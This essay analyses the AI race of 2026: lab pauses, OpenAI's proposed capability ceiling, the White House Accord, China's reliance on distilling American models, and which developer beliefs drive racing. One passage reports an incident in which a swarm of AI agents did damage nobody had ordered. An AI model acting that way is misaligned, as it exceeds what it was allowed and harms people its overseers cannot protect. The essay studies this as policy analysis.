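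The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, sets no limit on the speed of AI development. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December on dates for carrying it out. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee. A company could meet all these deadlines while training new models as fast as its chips allowed.

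### The delay and the releases

Anthropic announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Anthropic would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

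Other measures came with the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also put off the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company.

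A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a capability ceiling in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, and society could raise the limits as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so they would need to agree on a method before adopting a common limit. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the ceiling or what would happen to a company that broke it.

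New models kept appearing throughout, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) and the blogger Mowshowitz record.

| | Restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and halts GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed a training run | Google begins a series of four Gemini 4 models |
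| November | Anthropic gives details of the delay and adopts the 14-day wait | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Google releases Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra is out by 26 November |

These releases are imperfect evidence of racing, because a company can release a finished model while it slows work on the next one. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of halting GPT-6.1 Astra, so withholding one model delayed its products only briefly. Google released four frontier models in about five weeks, even though its leaders had endorsed a slowdown and disclosed break-ins of their own.

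### How much slower

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

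The 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland's group also favours a far longer pause, so it was unlikely to see much value in six weeks. Still, the small effect is plausible, because most of what makes the next model better happens outside the one training run that Anthropic moved.

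Anthropic was also slowing down from a much higher speed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by the research organisation METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic cut that speed by a tenth, it would still be advancing at about 1.8 times the old rate.

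### What the leaders had come to believe

At Anthropic, the belief that very powerful AI is near clearly grew stronger in 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI can't yet build its successor without human help but may be able to soon. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement."

The test doesn't require everyone's timeline to move. If the median on a public forecasting site moved later while Amodei's estimate moved earlier, Anthropic would presumably still act on his. Public forecasts don't show how far the timelines of other companies' leaders moved, and few of those leaders have given dates.

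The prize doesn't seem to have shrunk either. Amodei still says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic tells investors in its stock-market prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed and doesn't want a race with a single winner, but a company could want that and still expect a single winner.

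So developers delayed a training run, halted a release and asked for limits on themselves, even though their timelines had shortened and they thought the prize for winning was as large as before. This counts against the claim that such beliefs are enough to make developers race harder. The beliefs may still have some effect, because one risky choice, using AI to do AI research, may have become more common. Anthropic was using AI for more and more of its own research, and METR's researchers thought this explained much of its faster progress. The 14-day wait only interrupts this use of AI.

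The most obvious explanation for the restraint is that people came to see AI as riskier. The Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents did damage that nobody had ordered, was the kind of event that would change their minds. Behaviour also matched belief, since company leaders who took the warnings seriously wanted to slow down and officials who considered them exaggerated didn't. But the two groups also had different rivals. American companies can hope for a law that binds their American competitors, while the officials' rival is China, which Congress can't bind.

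Risk estimates that rose are hard to find. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15–25%. If Amodei's estimate was the same before the summer, his overall fear of AI may have changed less than his fear of what could happen within a year.

Amodei also changed his mind about what delay can achieve. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's terms, the value of a month has risen, which could lead a developer to slow down without becoming any more pessimistic.

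The year 2026 is a poor experiment because the same events caused all these changes. Recursive self-improvement brings AGI closer, makes it more dangerous and gives researchers better models to study.

### Money, listing, law and advantage

Anthropic wasn't short of money. It had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion, Mowshowitz calculates, and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. But it may have been short of computing power. Another commenter on LessWrong suggests that Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle. Outsiders can't rule this out because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original schedule.

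The stock-market listing suggests a more cynical explanation. Amodei published his essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and they rose 15.9% that day. Some of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the shares at that day's close. But investors plainly didn't punish the delay, and a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much might have chosen a very similar one.

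However, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risk factors in its prospectus. It warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches, which mocks the announcement, believes that Anthropic delayed something. The listing may explain when and how prominently Anthropic publicised the delay, but it explains the delay itself less well. Anthropic also couldn't be sure that investors would approve, because AI shares had fallen in September after the first calls for a slowdown. And OpenAI postponed its own listing, so a desire to please new shareholders can't explain both companies' behaviour.

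Companies sometimes behave well because they expect a law. In September they had little reason to expect one, since Congress was divided and the president was hostile. They might instead have wanted to shape a later law. UA.News reports that Anthropic had promoted a draft bill in Congress, and that after it leaked in October, one of the company's main lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei opposes most overriding of state laws. He also argues that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued, which Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company looking for the weakest possible law would not ask for these things, though it might claim to want them after an embarrassing leak.

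Critics also suspect that the leaders want to protect their lead. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier developers would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, thinks American companies are nervous about China's progress. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he says in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Replying to the general charge, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is public and the public distrusts the industry.

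A company that wants to protect its lead has good reason to ask for a law but little reason to delay alone. It could lobby for limits that burden its rivals and keep training at full speed until Congress acted. The proposed waiting period would also burden the leaders most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a company a few months behind could use the time to catch up. Established companies would gain more from expensive audits than from a waiting period, because small competitors would find the audits harder to afford.

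These motives are compatible, and each explains one part of the record best. But a greater fear of what agents might soon do, combined with a belief that time had become more useful, explains more of the record. It accounts for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, and for the move of staff into safety work, which would be a lot to do just for publicity.

### Slowing down in company

Companies were much more willing to copy Anthropic's promise about evaluators than its delay. By early December OpenAI had agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, and the White House Accord called for similar steps across the industry. Admitting evaluators reduces a company's privacy somewhat but hardly slows it down. No rival is known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic did, which is roughly what Gan's model predicts when one lab shows restraint.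 This pattern is also what we would expect if competition constrained developers that wanted to be careful, because they would agree more readily to safeguards that didn't affect their position in the race.

Amodei attributes such copying to what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, rivalry sometimes makes developers more careful, and race intensity is negative on those measures. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which leads others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

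The companies' statements about their rivals also fit the view that competition constrains them. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that cautious developers aren't at a "competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, treats pacing as something the whole industry must do together. These statements are convenient for companies that don't want to slow down, but a sincere and frightened company would make them too.

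Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage, and calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma. The situation Martin describes is closer to a trust dilemma, because assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma. Evaluators who can confirm that a rival has slowed down might therefore be enough. If the companies are wrong that they would hold back once assured, they will need the binding law that Amodei asks for.

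A company can also want everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone. RogerDearnaley imagines that Amodei gives AI an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then help only if it made the others careful enough to raise their chance above 80%. A limit on all developers could improve on both figures. The percentages are a commenter's guesses and are favorable to Anthropic, but a company that believed something like them would behave much as Anthropic has.

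Race intensity may even have risen during the slowdown, because it depends on what a developer would do without rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic did not delay its next model in the spring and would not have done so even without rivals. By the autumn it was more worried and delayed its next model by six weeks, but without rivals it would have delayed by 30. The company became more careful, but the caution it gave up because of its rivals grew from nothing to 24 weeks.

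Amodei's own figures suggest this too. He thinks an extra year or two would make a great difference, but he chose a delay of six weeks, and he calls even that "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A year or two is also longer than the lead he thinks American companies have over China, which is 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six or seven months. Rivalry does not explain the whole gap between six weeks and a year or two, since he also writes that he wants AI to cure diseases soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

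January should provide a better test. If Anthropic's security is still inadequate and the company waits longer while its rivals release stronger models, fear of the technology will have outweighed fear of falling behind. If it starts training just after a rival's launch, with the security work unfinished, competition will be the better explanation. Only people inside Anthropic can see whether that work is finished, but they now include the embedded evaluators.

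## What changing the beliefs would do

A campaign to reduce racing by changing minds could target four beliefs: that AGI is near, that arriving first brings a lasting advantage, that the danger is small, and that rivals intend to race. The evidence is much stronger against some of these beliefs than others, and weakening the wrong one could make developers less careful.

### Longer timelines

Little recent evidence would help persuade developers that AGI is far away. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and scores on very hard mathematics problems are now close to perfect. A forecaster can still honestly say that the date is uncertain, but would have to convince company leaders who see new models months before outsiders do.

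New products may change people's minds more easily than arguments do. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis until ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models and AGI were a good bet. A run of disappointing models could lead people to expect AGI later, but nobody can deliberately bring that about.

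If developers came to expect AGI later, those who mainly want the prize would have less reason to cut tests short or to hand research over to their models early. But those who mainly fear a catastrophe might become less careful, as can happen in the RAND model of two countries. Companies might also put off expensive security work, and fewer researchers might choose to work on alignment. If AGI then came sooner than expected, they would have lost time they could have used to prepare.

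### Whether a lead would last

The evidence against the advantage belief is much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and a model typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Customers also seem to switch quickly. Graylin cites data from the coding tool Cursor, whose users' favourite model changed nearly every month in 2025.

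This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 prediction that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. However, the index ranks only models that Epoch can test, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released. A small group of companies can also keep overtaking each other while the group pulls away from everyone else.

Short leads don't necessarily discourage racing. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Someone who expects a permanent prize at the end of the race will see a small lead as a reason to hurry. A company that expects to lose first place within seven weeks may also feel pressure to release its next model sooner.

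The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it. They imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also note that followers can copy leaders' discoveries or steal their models.

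A country with a large technical lead in AI might still gain power slowly. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. An army also needs large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics is too slow for AI to build them quickly. Ding has argued elsewhere that countries gain more by spreading such technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools.

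Mateusz, in an analysis of the belief for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a much stronger side cannot always impose its will on its opponent. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet he considers all three wars failures. He warns that if superintelligence brought only a moderate advantage, the race could end in a standoff like the Cold War, in which both sides are better armed but no safer.

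The best argument on the other side is that AI may soon do most AI research. Suppose AI advances one level a month and a country needs a 15-level lead to dominate a rival. A country that is six months ahead leads by only six levels. But if it then automates research and advances five times as fast, its lead will pass 15 levels in a little over two months and reach 30 by the time its rival automates research six months later.

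If the rival automates its research only two months after the leader, the gap never exceeds 10 levels. Several American companies a month or two apart could therefore leave China far behind without any of them defeating the others. Progress might also slow as the easy discoveries run out, which would shrink every gap. Nobody knows how far automated research can go, and the 17 changes of lead are weak evidence about it, because most of them happened before AI contributed much to its own development.

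The evidence so far counts heavily against a lasting commercial lead and less heavily against a decisive military one. To change the race, it would have to be accepted by powerful people such as Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said in a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Anthropic wants democracies to have a "commanding lead" by 2028, partly because it thinks a close contest would be destabilising. Proving that leads don't last wouldn't answer that concern, since even a temporary lead could give a careful developer time to test.

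A developer that stopped believing in a lasting lead would have less reason to shorten its tests, hide its results or refuse a joint limit. But it would also have less reason to guard its models, because it would lose less if they were stolen, even though the stolen models would be just as dangerous.

### What China would do if America slowed

Many Americans who would like to slow down AI development think that China would then take the lead. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis concluding that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people commonly think, and that the United States could therefore regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

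China's models are about six to seven months behind American ones, but ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. It calls following this way "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known method is distillation, in which a company asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, adopt techniques that others have shown to work, and steal secrets.

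The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It attributes half of the difference between that lead and no lead, about 6.5 months, to distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the other kinds of drafting add a little more.

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow down. In the first, American companies accept limits on their computing power or on using AI to automate AI research. They would probably lose only part of their lead, because each further advance requires several times as much computing power as the last. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, and every doubling counts equally, one doubling is worth about 3.25 months. American companies with a 6.5-month lead could then give up half their computing power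 and keep about half the lead, but would lose all of it if they gave up three-quarters.

In the second, companies keep developing at full speed but hold finished models back for longer to test them. If drafting saves Chinese companies six months and each release is delayed by another six, they wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't really slowing down, because the companies' private models would keep improving. The delay would allow more testing before release, but it wouldn't make early automation of research any safer.

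Both conclusions depend on several uncertain estimates:

- The seven-month gap comes from comparing release dates. American companies often keep models private for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the true lead.
- There is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress relied partly on DeepSeek's published experiments.
- China is closest in coding, which may be the most dangerous area because AI research is mostly software work. An average gap could therefore overstate the lead where it matters most.
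- Neither case is a complete halt, so the analysis doesn't show that America could stop for years and remain ahead.

American companies are also trying to prevent the copying that the analysis describes. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, which would give American companies more room to slow down. But Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

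Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has already banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason is that copying Claude could let ByteDance catch up but would make it hard to get ahead. If other Chinese companies do the same, they may fall further behind at first and become more independent later.

Tighter chip controls could widen the US lead too. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that China gets almost a quarter of its AI computing power by renting machines remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. The US government has now made such renting much harder, and Tencent's president says the company's model training will slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the lag of freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, could grow to nine months from the current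 three to six.

This may be the most useful evidence for an official who distrusts China, because it doesn't require trusting China to show restraint. Even if China raced as fast as it could, the United States would probably still be ahead after a moderate slowdown. The same evidence could make an official complacent about the risks of a longer pause or of spying.

### Greater fear and less suspicion

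The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to believe that fast development is safe, but experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the disagreement is partly related to how well experts know safety research. Among AI experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems too capable for people to check directly, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Teaching the idea might make experts more worried, but worried people may also be more likely to learn about it.

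Greater fear of AI's dangers should encourage testing, security and joint limits. But a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals may respond by trying to arrive first. Fear may also have little effect in the middle of a race, just as raising the risk had little effect in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. They conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, rather than address only individual risk. That seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test it.

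Beliefs about rivals are also hard to change, because American suspicion of China isn't mainly about AI. Evidence that China's government isn't racing to superintelligence may therefore do little to reduce it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. Suspicion is also politically useful. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

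A developer that trusted its rivals more would find joint limits much easier to accept. It could also relax its security too much. A company may want to copy a good model even if it isn't racing to superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

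### Experiments on race framing

If talk of a race changes what people want, changing that talk might help. The most direct test is GovAI's 2019 survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One group of Americans read that their country should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second group read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people, and a control group read no article.

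The message about staying ahead had little effect. The warning quoting Musk reduced support for more American investment in military AI by 27%, but the warning quoting Hawking had no clear effect. The messenger or the wording may have mattered more than the danger, or the difference may be due to chance. The experiment also can't show the effect of race framing alone, because all participants, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

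Race framing seems to affect opinions about weapons more strongly. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30% of people supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were developing it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found a similar effect for weapons that choose their own targets. He said in a lecture that moral objections faded when people heard that America's adversaries were already developing them (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News).

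Other polls suggest that the public wants both safety and leadership. RAND found that 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) finds majorities of 59% to 78% for federal oversight under eight wordings. The support therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, though the institute campaigns on AI safety, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

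None of these studies tested developers. A voter who reads a headline gives up nothing by preferring safety, but a chief executive who acts on that preference may lose customers. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which laws voters would accept than about how companies would behave.

### Private doubts and public restraint

Suppose someone privately persuades the heads of two companies that winning matters half as much as they thought. In the earlier example, a developer that puts the risk of losing control at 20% is justified in building if it thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to build. Their new view raises that threshold to 78%. But neither company knows that the other has changed its mind, so if each still thinks its rival is 90% likely to build, both carry on.

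Now suppose that neither company changes its mind about the prize, but inspectors show each that the other has stopped. Each company's estimate of the chance that the other is racing falls to 10%, and holding back is then safe enough for both. Public restraint works here because, unlike private persuasion, it changes what each company expects of the other. It would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by racing whatever the other does.

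Inspectors also have to be able to check the restraint. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposed and OpenAI has partly accepted, could confirm when a training run starts or how long testing lasts. Checking between countries is harder. Nvidia says it can now track the location of its chips, which might one day help verify a limit on computing power, but a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers.

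### Remedies that leave the beliefs alone

Developers could follow a common rule while still believing that AGI is near and that the winner takes everything. In Gan's model, such a rule removes most of the danger if people will accept a delay of several years. Getting everyone to accept the rule is difficult. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that a race mindset makes each great power wary of limits that might restrain it more than its rival.

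A rule for American companies alone avoids that problem, and ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could adopt one without giving up too much. It would also have public support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, though the preference for safety was not statistically significant in China.

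Safety rules that put little burden on developers may also have little effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists proposals such as publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether models can attack infrastructure. It correctly argues that these would barely affect the American lead, but for the same reason they would barely slow development, though they would do more to improve testing and reduce secrecy.

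In Gan's model, sharing all findings immediately would slow companies as much as the common rule does. Distillation already forces American companies to share in a limited way, and Anthropic complains that Chinese companies release nearly equal models without safeguards against misuse. Sharing works best if everyone who receives the findings is careful, but countries that distrust each other are unlikely to believe the others will be.

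Agreeing to share the benefits of winning would make losing less frightening and, as in Tan's model, could remove the reason to deploy at an expected loss. In a passage Mateusz quotes, Amodei has suggested that democracies could offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting the democracies' strategy. But a winner strong enough to dominate the world could break its promise to share. The more a rival believes that winning brings a decisive advantage, the less it can trust such an offer. Companies could make a more credible promise, because courts can enforce contracts between them.

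Of the three, a common rule for American companies looks the most practical. It covers the rivals that are closest to each other, inspectors could enforce it, and it doesn't require trust in China or the publication of dangerous research.

### Would every risky choice become less common?

If beliefs cause racing, and racing causes all five risky choices, then changing the beliefs should reduce all five. The table shows the likely effect of each change on a developer that has been racing.

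| Risky choice | AGI seems further away | A lead seems less valuable | AI seems more dangerous | Rivals seem readier to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing | Less likely, unless concern about safety fades | Less likely | Less likely, unless the developer hurries to beat a careless rival | Less likely |
| Early automation of AI research | Less likely | Less likely, though it still saves money | Unclear, since it could also help safety research | Less likely |
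| Weak security | Could become more likely | Could become more likely | Less likely | Could become more likely |
| Secrecy about capabilities | Little change | Less likely | Unclear, since some results are dangerous to publish | Less likely |
| Refusal of joint limits | Unclear, since limits seem less urgent | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

These are judgements based on the models and evidence, not measurements. They suggest that the claim is roughly right for testing and joint limits but wrong for security, because rivalry is also a reason to protect AI models. A government that reduced the intensity of the race would still need to require strong security.

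The claim also depends on the right people changing their minds. In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win sets the level of risk. That developer is likely to be the hardest to persuade, but a binding rule would apply to it even if it wasn't persuaded.
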